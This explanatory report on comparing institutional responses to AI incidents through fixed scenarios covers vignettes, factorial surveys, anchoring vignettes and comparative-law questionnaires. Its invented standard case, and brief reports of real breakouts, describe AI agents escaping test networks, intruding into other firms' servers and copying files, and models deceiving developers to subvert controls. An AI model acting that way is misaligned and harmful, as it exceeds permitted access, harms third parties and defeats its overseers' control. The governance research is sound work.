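# Using fixed hypothetical scenarios to compare how institutions would handle AI incidents

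## What a fixed scenario is and what an answer to it states

A fixed scenario is an invented event that a researcher describes in the same way to several people or institutions to compare their answers. Lawyers, sociologists and emergency planners used the method long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. In AI governance, researchers use it to find out how regulators, AI companies and governments would handle an accident or security breach involving an AI system, and where their answers differ.

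Real events make a poor basis for that comparison. Two institutions seldom face the same event, and when they do, one often hears of it earlier or knows more about it. Outsiders also see only part of the record. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observed at the end of November 2026 that companies themselves decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. An invented case avoids both problems because every respondent starts from the same facts. However, the researcher collects descriptions of conduct rather than observing it.

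A *stated response* is what an institution, or someone speaking for it, says it would do. An *observed response* is what the institution did when a comparable event occurred. *Predictive validity* is how closely the two match. Observed responses are harder to establish than this definition suggests. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed 638 reports on 48 AI incidents, counts only public, official responses from the company, organisation or person allegedly responsible. A company that repaired the fault and told its regulator but made no public statement would appear to have done nothing.

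### Incidents, institutions and responses

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes the limits that its operators set. Official definitions are mostly narrower, and they disagree about whether close calls count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that drafts common policy standards, separates incidents from hazards. According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an *incident* leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment, while a *hazard* could plausibly lead to one of these. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public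 catalogue, includes near harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened. California's law on advanced AI does too, except when a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, and New York has adopted California's wording.

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Legislators approximate capability by the amount of computing used in training, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, a model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would come under the European duties but not the Californian ones. Neither threshold is stable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which companies can meet their duties under the AI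 Act, was written with five to fifteen companies in mind, but its chairs warned that hundreds of models could cross the EU threshold within a few years.

Comparisons cover three kinds of institution. Regulators have legal power over companies. Examples are the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. AI companies hold the logs that show what went wrong. National governments can take steps that regulators cannot, such as raising an incident with another country. These categories sometimes overlap; for example, the Californian office belongs to the governor.

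Six responses can be compared. A company can *report* the event to an authority. Anyone with access to the records can *investigate* it. Someone can *warn* the victim, other firms or the public. A company or regulator can *restrict* the model by switching off a feature, pausing a release or withdrawing the product. A state can *punish* through fines or prosecution. Authorities can *cooperate abroad* with their counterparts.

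A comparison has to ask about each of these separately. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes reporting from response. Reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after a defined trigger, and response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum adds that a duty to report does not create any capacity to respond. The OECD's scheme makes a similar division. Perset and colleagues list 29 criteria for a common report and leave each country to decide what to do once the report arrives. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), India goes further, with guidelines for a national incident database that keep reporting free of any threat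 of penalty.

### The standard case

The following incident is invented. It is the standard case, on which each method of comparison can be tried out:

> An AI company runs an internal security test of one of its models, which is working as an agent. During the test, the agent leaves the test network, enters the servers of another firm in a second country and copies private files. The company finds out, but the other firm does not know. Nobody is physically harmed. The model is on sale in three jurisdictions.

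An *agent* here is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps, without a person approving each one.

Each detail of the scenario raises a question about how an institution would respond. Because the test is internal, a respondent must decide whether rules about products on the market apply to an event inside a company. Because no one is injured, the answers can distinguish institutions that wait for harm from those that act on a close call. The victim doesn't know what happened, so the respondent must consider whether someone should warn them. The involvement of a second country raises the question of cooperation, and sales in three jurisdictions give several regulators a claim to act at once.

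The definitions can classify this case differently, even before anyone chooses a response. The AI Incident Database's definition includes near-harms, so it clearly covers the case. Under the OECD's definitions, the case is an incident if the copying breached legally protected rights, and otherwise probably a hazard.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) reversed the fixed-scenario design in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They applied one fixed set of criteria to ten incidents, then altered details to see when the result changed. Their framework has three outcomes: "escalate" when countries need to coordinate, "alert" when they need to share information or lend support, and "discard". The standard case comes out as "escalate" if the agent's escape counts as a loss of developer control, because the framework escalates such events without waiting for harm. Otherwise it would probably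 be an "alert", as a cross-border event without severe damage. The classification is not obvious. One of the ten incidents involved an autonomous agent pursuing its own aims, and although Gomez and colleagues filed it under loss of control, it came out only as an alert.

Two variants of the standard case change one fact each. In the open-weights variant, the company has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training and needed to run the model. Restricting the model then becomes mostly ineffective, because strangers hold working copies that the company cannot recall. In the hospital variant, the intrusion takes down a hospital's systems, still without injuring anyone. The harm is now tangible, and the authorities have far less time to deliberate. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts AI crisis scenarios along six axes. The open-weights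 variant changes how widely a dangerous capability has spread, and the hospital variant changes whether the harm is tangible. Neither changes the axes of intent and autonomy, because nobody intended the intrusion and no person approved it.

The words "still without injuring anyone" matter in the hospital variant because, under SB 53, loss of control of a frontier model becomes reportable when it causes death or bodily injury. If the scenario didn't say whether patients were hurt, respondents would be answering about two different events, and the researcher couldn't tell which one each respondent had imagined.

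### Three ways of putting the case

A *vignette* is a short written case followed by questions about what the respondent would do or judge. Every respondent gets the same text and questions, except where the researcher deliberately changes something. In a *factorial survey*, the researcher varies details at random to measure the effect of each. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment on public administration, used one text that described the benefits of AI and others that added a paragraph on a single risk, such as excessive dependence on the technology. A factorial survey using the standard case might tell half the regulators that the victim knows of the intrusion and the other half that it does not. Researchers can also use vignettes without respondents. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) checked the same invented conduct against the AI policies of 20 Australian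 universities, so the answers came from the written rules and not from officials.

A *questionnaire* puts the same case and questions to legal experts in many jurisdictions, who explain how their local rules apply. Their answers therefore describe a legal system, not their own intentions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a simpler method with no case, applying the same six criteria on incident reporting to each country. Four concern arrangements, such as an official reporting channel or a legal duty to use it, and two concern conduct, such as whether officials have published records of specific incidents they have handled since 2024. Identical questions do not guarantee comparable answers. The twenty-jurisdiction study that describes India's database found that reporting periods, where the rules specify any, could not be compared.

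A *tabletop exercise* is a discussion in which people play decision-makers facing a scenario that unfolds in turns. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes the form instructors use in cybersecurity training, where every team gets the same prompts and works out its own answers under time pressure. The organiser fixes the opening situation and the later prompts, but each team's conversation differs. Many official exercises do not compare institutions. In 2024, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, held a four-hour exercise in which people from government and industry worked through an incident involving an AI-enabled system together, which gives one joint answer. To compare institutions, an organiser would have to run the same script with several groups that cannot hear one another.

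### Five things an answer can state

Suppose the company in the standard case is Californian, its model is large enough to fall under SB 53, and a researcher puts the case to an official in the state's Office of Emergency Services. The official could give five different answers without contradicting themselves. The statute behind the answer on the law is real, but the case, the official, the office's plan and the exercise are all invented.

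| What the answer states | A question that asks for it | The official's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the law requires | Must the company report this to you? | "No." |
| What the plan says | What is your procedure if you hear of it? | "The duty officer logs it and calls the federal cyber agency the same day." |
| What the speaker expects | What do you think would happen? | "We would learn of it from a journalist, weeks late, and the governor's staff would take over." |
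| What the speaker thinks right | What should happen? | "The company should ring the victim today." |
| What a group decides in role | What did your team choose in the exercise? | "We asked the company to suspend the agent everywhere." |

Only the expectation is a forecast, and only the next comparable event can show it to be wrong. A court can correct the statement of the law, and anyone with a copy of the plan can correct the statement of what it says. No event can refute the opinion about what is right, because institutions often fail to do what their own staff think they should. If a researcher asks only "How would your institution respond?", each respondent chooses which kind of answer in the table to give. Two officials who agree on everything can then appear to disagree because one described the law and the other said what ought to happen.

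Even statements of law need interpretation. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The standard case mentions no injury, no damage on that scale and no deception, so the company has no duty to report.

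The California law's definition excludes what happens in a safety evaluation only if it is deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. If the agent in the standard case had injured someone during its internal test, the definition would not exempt the company. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, described the exclusion more broadly after a real breakout in 2026, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation in which OpenAI's models escaped.

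In Europe the answer is probably the opposite. Companies that sign the European Commission's chapter commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within days. This commitment lasts for a model's whole life. But the chapter's glossary gives precedence to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a "serious incident" by four kinds of harm, none of which is a cyberattack as such. A company lawyer could therefore ask which of the four the copying of files had caused. The most likely answer is an infringement of fundamental rights, if the files contain personal data. In the hospital variant, the dispute would instead be about whether the outage was "irreversible", a condition the Act applies to disruption of critical infrastructure.

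Reasonable readers disagree even about texts much simpler than an AI statute. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, an independent second coder agreed only moderately with the first classification of what the Australian universities' policies allowed students to do with chatbots, and most disagreements were at the borders between categories. So one lawyer's reading of a new AI statute is weak evidence of what a regulator will conclude.

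Plans can go well beyond the law. CISA's (2025) playbook for AI security incidents describes how companies can voluntarily share information and what the agency does when it receives it. An official who answers from such a document accurately describes actions that no statute requires. But the procedure starts when the agency receives information, and in the standard case only company employees have that information, so even an excellent plan may never be used.

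A decision made by a group in role is the kind of answer least like ordinary speech. The players reach it by arguing under a time limit, with prompts that an organiser wrote, and it may be a choice that no member would have made alone. That could bring it closer to a real decision, since real decisions also come out of arguments, or it could reflect little more than who talked most. The format alone can't show which is true, so the decision has to be compared with what happened later.

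### Who speaks for an institution

Few decisions about a serious incident belong to one person, so even a clear forecast from a well-placed official may not match what the institution would do. The Frontier Model Forum's account of incident response inside a company starts with the technical, legal and security teams, then adds outside counsel, forensic consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. These people may disagree. In the standard case, the head of security may want to call the victim that evening, while counsel may ask for a week to work out what the company would concede by calling. The European code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which suggests that companies worry about reports being taken as one.

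A company's answer may also depend on its rivals. The Forum notes that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. A company's honest answer to "Would you tell other developers?" may therefore be "If they would tell us", an option that surveys seldom offer.

Public authorities divide the decision in other ways. Under SB 53, either the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass a company's report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after weighing trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. An official in either office can describe that office's habits, but what the state does with the report may depend on the other office or on a governor facing an election.

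A country may have no single position to state. Hoefer (2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*) describes an example from October 2026, when the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A researcher who put the standard case to "the United States" that month could have been told that disclosure was compulsory or that it was optional, depending on which office answered.

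A comparison needs to record who answered, what post they held, and whether anyone else in the institution approved the answer. A legal adviser's personal view and a text that a minister has approved are both stated responses, but they carry different weight, and a table with one cell per country doesn't show the difference.

Sometimes one person's answer is treated as the institution's. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, thought the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, cites this as the position of California officials and contrasts it with the EU, whose authorities OpenAI did notify.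 Snow's answer matches the reporting requirements in the text of SB 53, but we can't infer from it what the office would have done if OpenAI had reported the hack anyway.

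## Written cases with details varied at random

When an official says that the company in the standard case need not report, the answer doesn't show which fact decided it. The official may have relied on the absence of injuries, the foreign victim, or an assumption about something the text never mentioned. The researcher could ask, but experiments with judges have shown that people often leave out the reason that influenced them. A factorial survey does not depend on their explanations.

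### Building the versions

The researcher first chooses a few details that might matter. For the standard case, these could be whether there is a hospital outage, whether the model's weights are open or closed, and whether the firm whose files the agent copies is foreign or domestic. These three details give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the standard case (no outage, closed weights, foreign firm). Each further detail with two options doubles the number, so six details would give 64 versions.

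All eight texts should be identical except for the sentences that carry the three details, and changing one detail should not lead readers to assume that others have changed too, a condition called information equivalence. The details must also be compatible. If the researcher also varied whether the company could recall every copy of the model, half of the open-weights versions would be impossible. Respondents notice unrealistic cases. The online appendix to economist Stefanie Stantcheva's *How to Run Surveys* cites a German survey on fair pay in which many people thought that some of the invented earners were unrealistic. It also cites an experiment in which presenting the cases as text or as tables made no difference, but letting respondents pick any number caused more measurement problems than a fixed rating scale.

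The third step is to assign the versions at random, so the officials who read about the hospital should not differ systematically from their colleagues in seniority, training or temperament. If their average answer differs from their colleagues' by more than chance would explain, the outage caused the difference.

When respondents are scarce, each can judge several versions. *Conjoint* experiments often do this by showing, side by side, two options that differ in several features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of citizens in seven countries, asked each person to compare nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in, among other things, whether government authorities or technology firms would be in charge. Stantcheva, drawing on the statistical literature, gives two conditions for repeating the task. Choices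 must be stable from one round to the next, and neither the order nor the earlier rounds may affect them. An official who has just read about a hospital losing its systems may well find the next version trivial, which would break the second condition.

Finally, the researcher estimates the effect of each detail by subtracting averages. The effect of the outage is the average answer to the four versions with an outage minus the average answer to the four without. The researcher then regroups the same answers to estimate the effects of open weights and of a foreign victim. Because each answer contributes to all three estimates, the design needs fewer officials than three separate experiments would.

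### Baselines and sensitivities

For a single regulator, the model behind these subtractions is

> answer = a + b₁ × outage + b₂ × open weights + b₃ × foreign victim + error

Each detail equals 1 if the version contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The *baseline*, a, is the average answer when all three are 0, so the case has no outage, closed weights and a domestic victim. Each b is the effect of one detail. The error covers the other reasons that two officials at the same regulator answer the same text differently.

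Each regulator has its own baseline (a) and its own sensitivities (the b's). If two regulators differ only in their baselines, one is more alarmed than the other by the same amount for every incident. If their sensitivities differ, the gap between them depends on the facts of the incident.

In the following example, officials at two regulators rate from 1 to 5 how urgently the government should act. All the numbers are invented.

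| Hospital outage | Weights | Victim | Regulator A (average) | Regulator B (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Closed | Domestic | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| No | Closed | Foreign (the standard case) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| No | Open | Domestic | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| No | Open | Foreign | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Yes | Closed | Domestic | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Yes | Closed | Foreign | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Yes | Open | Domestic | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Open | Foreign | 4.6 | 4.4 |

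A's baseline rating is 3.8 and B's is 3.2. The outage raises A's average rating by 0.4, from 4.0 to 4.4, and B's by 1.0, from 3.3 to 4.3. Open weights add 0.2 to A's ratings and 0.4 to B's. A foreign victim raises A's ratings by 0.2 and lowers B's by 0.2, perhaps because B considers a foreign victim another government's responsibility.

A researcher who gave both regulators only the standard case would report that A is more alarmed, by a full point. One who happened to choose a domestic outage involving an open-weights model would report the opposite. Each finding would be accurate for the version tested, but the researcher would be wrong to treat it as a general difference between the regulators.

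The difference in sensitivity is also easy to misread. The outage raises B's average far more than A's because B starts lower, not because B is more worried about hospital outages. With an outage, the averages are 4.4 for A and 4.3 for B. Stantcheva warns of this problem when researchers compare effects between groups, and cites the remedy of reporting each group's average for every setting alongside the effects.

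In the invented numbers, each detail has the same effect in every version, but this may not be true of real answers. If an outage alarmed officials only when strangers also held copies of the AI model, its average effect would not match its effect either with or without those copies, and the statistical model would need another term for the combination. The average would also depend on how often each version appeared in the survey. Using all eight versions equally treats AI incidents with a hospital outage as just as common as those without one, which is surely wrong. Stantcheva cites a method that weights versions by how common they are in the world, but researchers would have to guess these frequencies for AI incidents.

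Recruiting enough officials is a harder problem. Suppose that 80 people at each regulator take part, ten per version, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. Each estimated effect then has a margin of error of about ±0.44. B's reaction to the outage is clearly real, A's could just about be due to chance, and the effects of 0.2 are too small to detect. The difference between the two regulators' reactions, which is the main result of the comparison, is 0.6, slightly less than its margin of error of 0.62. Halving that margin would take four times as many officials. Few regulators can have even 80 people who would help to decide about an AI incident, and an average gives a trainee's rating the same weight as the director's.

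### Anchoring vignettes

The design also has a weakness that adding respondents would not fix. Regulator A's higher baseline may mean that its officials take AI incidents more seriously, or only that they tend to give higher ratings. Random assignment can't separate the two explanations, because officials with that tendency would give higher ratings to every version of the case.

Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on health in India. People in Kerala live longest and report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. Judged by these reports alone, Kerala would seem to have the worst health.

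King and colleagues' solution was to have every respondent rate themselves and several invented people on the same scale. Everyone rates the same invented people, so if two respondents rate them differently, the difference comes from how they use the scale, apart from random error. The researcher can then interpret each self-rating relative to that respondent's ratings of the invented people. The descriptions of these invented people are called *anchoring vignettes*.

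In June 2002, researchers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question for five invented people without clean drinking water. The cases range from the most say to the least, starting with Alison, who joins her neighbours in supporting an opposition candidate who seems about to win, and ending with Moses, who cannot vote, thinks that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

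Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office in an election widely declared free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. When King and colleagues placed each self-rating relative to the same person's ratings of the five hypothetical people, the order of the countries reversed. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had put themselves below Moses, one of the five. The samples were pretests, and no independent measure of political say existed to check the result against, so the evidence for the corrected order is the known history of the two countries, which is hard to dispute.

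The same correction works for regulators. Suppose that A and B, each treated as a single respondent, also rate two other incidents as anchors. In the minor one, a shop's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong price and the shop corrects it the same day. In the severe one, an AI system at a bank posts the records of 100,000 customers on the open web. These ratings are invented too.

| | Minor anchor | Severe anchor | Standard case |
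|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Regulator B | 1 | 3 | 3 |

On raw scores, A looks more alarmed by the standard case, 4 against 3. But A puts it halfway between the chatbot's error and the bank's leak, while B ranks it with the leak. King and colleagues' simplest method turns this into a code. With two anchors, a case scores 1 if the respondent rates it below the minor anchor, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between the two, 4 if equal to the severe anchor and 5 if above it. A's code is 3 and B's is 4. Where averages or finer scales are available, a formula places the case on a line running from 0 at the minor anchor to 1 at the severe one:

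> position = (case − minor anchor) ÷ (severe anchor − minor anchor)

That gives (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3) = 0.5 for A and (3 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 1 for B. The formula puts B above A in all eight versions in the earlier table. Rescaling doesn't change how A's sensitivities compare with B's, because both regulators rated the anchors two points apart. If A had rated the anchors 4 and 5, each of A's effects would have been twice as large after rescaling.

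The method rests on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a respondent uses the scale in the same way for the anchors as for the thing being measured. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands the anchors in the same way. The second is harder for regulators to meet than for citizens judging Alison and Moses. If A and B truly disagree about how serious an AI incident is, they may disagree about the anchors too, and the correction would then erase part of the disagreement it was meant to measure. B might rate the bank's leak low because its law assigns data protection to another agency. So the anchors should be events whose seriousness hardly anyone disputes, and the researcher should ask a few officials in each country to explain their ratings before relying on the anchors. Top ratings are also a problem, because a regulator that gives the leak a 5, as A did, has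 no higher rating for anything worse. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, a later paper on the technique, offers statistical methods for choosing and evaluating anchors.

### One case file, judges in seven countries

Comparative lawyers have run the kind of experiment that AI governance lacks, with real officials doing a real task. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the same appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The study appeared in a journal in 2021 as *Judges in the Lab*.

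The researchers adapted the case from the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia so that it would be foreign to all the judges. A general had supplied an army that he knew was committing war crimes, and the legal question was whether he was guilty of aiding those crimes only if his help was aimed specifically at them. Each judge had up to 55 minutes with the two sides' briefs, a statement of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier decision. Professional translators translated the file into the local language for all but the American and Indian judges. The judges upheld or overturned the conviction, gave brief reasons, and then set a sentence.

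Three details varied at random in a 2 × 3 × 3 design. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat or an unrepentant Serb nationalist, a difference that has no bearing on guilt. The earlier decision went against him, supported him weakly or supported him strongly, though the American judges, who took part first, did not get the strongly supportive version. The sentencing instructions used 10, 25 or 40 years as their example.

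Overall, 81% of the judges upheld the conviction. The rate was six percentage points lower with the strongly favourable precedent than with the hostile one, and nine points lower for the sympathetic defendant than for the other defendant. Chance could explain either gap, the first more easily. However, sentences tended to be longer when the example sentence in the instructions was longer.

The researchers also examined whether legal tradition shapes how judges think. Textbooks divide the world into common law countries (England and its former colonies), where earlier decisions bind the courts, and civil law countries, where codes and statutes are supposed to dominate. The computer logged which document each judge had on screen throughout the task, and the researchers compared these sequences. Nationality accounted for about 4% of the variation, a small share but higher than in any of 100,000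 random reshufflings of the country labels. Legal tradition accounted for less than 1%. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven countries, five stood out from the rest more sharply than the common law pair, India and the United States. Those two differed greatly from each other, with American judges spending the smallest share of their time on the statute of any group and Indian judges the second largest.

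So the countries differed, but not along the textbook line between common law and civil law. The finding covers only two common law countries, since the researchers failed to recruit judges in England. The remaining national differences are unexplained and could reflect age, since three-quarters of the Chinese judges were under 30 and about as many of the Americans were over 55. The same test would be easy to apply to AI. Anyone who expects regulators with binding AI statutes to answer differently from those with voluntary codes, for example, could check whether that division separates the answers better than arbitrary ones do.

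National law predicted the verdicts no better. Spamann and colleagues knew of good legal authority for the defendant in only two of the seven countries, Germany and Argentina, yet 81% of the German judges and 94% of the Argentinian judges upheld his conviction. The researchers suspect that the gravity of the war crimes swayed the judges.

### Reasons that respondents don't give

The Chinese part of the experiment shows how randomly varying a case can reveal influences that people may not report when asked directly. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official guiding cases, and in past surveys most Chinese judges said that precedent played a marginal role at most. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) found that 60% of the judges given the strongly favourable precedent overturned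 the conviction, against 14% and 18% of those given the other two precedents. Judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute, but only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Judges asked in a questionnaire whether precedent matters would have repeated the official doctrine. However, the group with the strong precedent was small, probably about ten judges, and precedent had hardly any effect across the seven countries together.

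In the American part, reported in Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), the judges' written reasons were misleading in the other direction. They dealt with precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. Yet the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors asked to predict the result had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character.

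That result alone doesn't show that American judges decide by sympathy. The gap was nine points across all seven countries, and it vanished in a later American experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case in a 2 × 2 × 2 design, the same size as the one for the standard case. The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the facts made one side or the other more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions, and none that sympathy did. Only seven or eight judges saw each of the eight versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A large effect from a single experiment of this size also deserves little trust until someone repeats it.

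Studies can include more respondents when the cases are shorter. In *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*, Rachlinski and Wistrich pooled 25 experiments that put hypothetical cases to more than 2,200 judges. They found that a judge's political ideology either made no difference or shifted decisions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparison of institutions needs this kind of estimate, which measures the effect of who is answering rather than what the case contains. Producing it took far more respondents than any AI regulator employs to handle AI incidents.

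Researchers who can't reach officials often settle for substitutes. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war crimes case to 91 students at elite American law schools and compared their decisions with those of 31 federal judges. The students followed the law and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. If students training for the same profession are poor substitutes, citizens or online volunteers are unlikely to show how a regulator's staff would answer.

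### The missing study of AI incidents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published vignette study that puts an AI incident to government officials or AI company staff. The closest work includes the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which asked citizens about rules rather than an accident, and *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, which tested university policies. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* acknowledges in its conclusion that fixed vignettes leave out sanctions, procedure, local context and disputes over evidence. It proposes that later research check whether the policy gaps that vignettes expose predict difficulties in complaints and actual decisions.

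Spamann and colleagues recruited judges at continuing education seminars, where they were already gathered and had an hour to spare. Researchers could recruit regulators' staff at training courses in the same way. Company employees are harder to reach, because many would answer only anonymously and the researcher must still verify where they work. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, faces this problem in a survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It recruits through channels that indicate where a respondent works and includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. The survey doesn't appear to use vignettes, but the same checks would work for a survey using the eight versions of the standard case.

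## One case put to legal experts in many jurisdictions

Few regulators have enough staff for a vignette study of AI incidents, but almost every jurisdiction has a lawyer who knows its rules. Since about 1960, comparative lawyers, who study how legal systems differ, have put the same cases to such experts in different countries. The experts report the law rather than their own inclinations, so one competent respondent per country can be enough where the law is clear.

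### From Cornell to Trento

Rudolf Schlesinger developed the method at Cornell Law School in a project to find the "common core" of the world's legal systems, the solutions they share. The project took about ten years and ended with two volumes on contract formation, published in 1968. Whitford (1970) describes the procedure in *Formation of Contracts*, a review of the volumes. Schlesinger first wrote a working paper on a topic, such as whether a statement is an offer or only an invitation to negotiate. The paper set out specific situations, mostly from reported court cases. Participants then wrote reports on how their legal systems would decide each situation and on what doctrinal grounds. They met at Cornell three times, for two to four months each time, to discuss the reports and draft a joint account of the similarities and differences. All of them endorsed the account.

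Schlesinger called this the factual method. Lawyers who use different concepts still have to decide the same dispute, and he reported that the participants never disagreed about what the issue was. For example, the ten systems the project covered in full took more than two approaches to withdrawing an offer. Most common law countries let people withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. Some civil law countries treat most offers as irrevocable. Others allow withdrawal but make the person who withdraws pay limited damages to anyone who has already relied on the offer. If Schlesinger had asked only whether offers are revocable, lawyers from that last group could have answered either yes or no.

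Whitford's main doubts concern the respondents. The reporter on South Africa had trained in Germany and taught in Australia, and his reports were short and seemed to come from textbooks. The reporter on Poland had lived abroad since the communists took power. Each topic had only one reporter per country, which hid disagreement among that country's lawyers. One such disagreement emerged because two reporters on different topics in English law happened to discuss the same 1891 case, *Gibbons v Proctor*, and disagreed about what the court had held and whether the case still counted.

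In 1995 Ugo Mattei and Mauro Bussani began a larger project at Trento in Italy, covering European contract, tort and property law. Mattei and Bussani (1995), in *The Trento Common Core Project*, compare their work to drawing a map, and the drafting of uniform laws for the future to "city planning". They also dropped the assumption that a country has one rule on each point. Statutes, court decisions and scholarly writing can each give a different rule, and even the official summary of a judgment may not match the judgment. The project calls these competing sources *legal formants*.

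The Trento editors ask for answers on three levels. At the first level, reporters state how the courts would decide the case, whether statutes and scholars agree, and whether the answer has changed over time. The second covers the reasons lawyers give, including rules from outside the field. The third covers anything else that affects the result, such as policy, economic conditions and the organisation of the courts. If a circumstance affects the law in any one country, the editors require the questionnaire to raise it in all of them.

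The standard case would fail that test as it stands. In Europe it matters whether the copied files contain personal data, and in China it matters how many people's data they contain. The case specifies neither, so two lawyers could give different answers because they imagined different files.

### Turning answers into scores

Economists took up the method to compare far more countries. In *Courts* (2003), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues asked law firms in 109 countries how a landlord evicts a tenant who has stopped paying rent, and how someone collects on a bounced cheque. Both disputes occur almost everywhere and go to ordinary lower courts. The economists fixed the amount of the claim, the characteristics of the parties and the merits of each side's argument. They placed the dispute in the country's largest city and ruled out a settlement. At each firm, a litigator wrote the answers, a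 colleague from the commercial department reviewed them, and both signed. The firms had to supply copies of the laws they cited.

To score the answers, the economists imagined a neighbour who settles the dispute by common sense, with no lawyers, written submissions or appeals. The further a country's rules depart from this ideal, the more *formal* its procedure. The economists scored seven areas from 0 to 1 and added the scores to get an index from 0 to 7. One area is the use of writing. If six of a procedure's eight stages are mostly in writing, that area scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

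The lawyers estimated that these simple disputes took more than 200 days on average. Disputes lasted longer in countries with more formal procedures, and the origin of a country's legal system explained around 40% of the differences in formality. But in the experiment on judges in seven countries, legal tradition explained less than 1% of the variation in how judges worked through a file. The two results are compatible, because countries can inherit different rules of procedure while their judges read a file in much the same way.

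The World Bank applied the same approach to business regulation. Its *Doing Business* reports, published separately from 2004, grew to cover eleven areas of regulation in 191 countries and drew on more than 15,000 lawyers, accountants, officials and other experts. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a review that the Bank commissioned, lists the assumptions behind each case. The firm in the tax case makes ceramic flower pots and employs 60 people. In the insolvency case it runs a hotel with 201 employees and owes money to 50 suppliers. The contract case concerns custom-made furniture worth twice the country's income per head, or $5,000 if that is more. The price is tied to income because a sum that is trivial in Switzerland could be very large in Malawi.

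These assumptions make the answers comparable, but they may describe a firm that hardly exists in some countries. The reviewers found that the age, ownership and legal form of real firms vary enormously between countries. They also found that the number of respondents varied widely, with only one or two people answering for 14% of the combinations of country and topic.

### The standard case under current law

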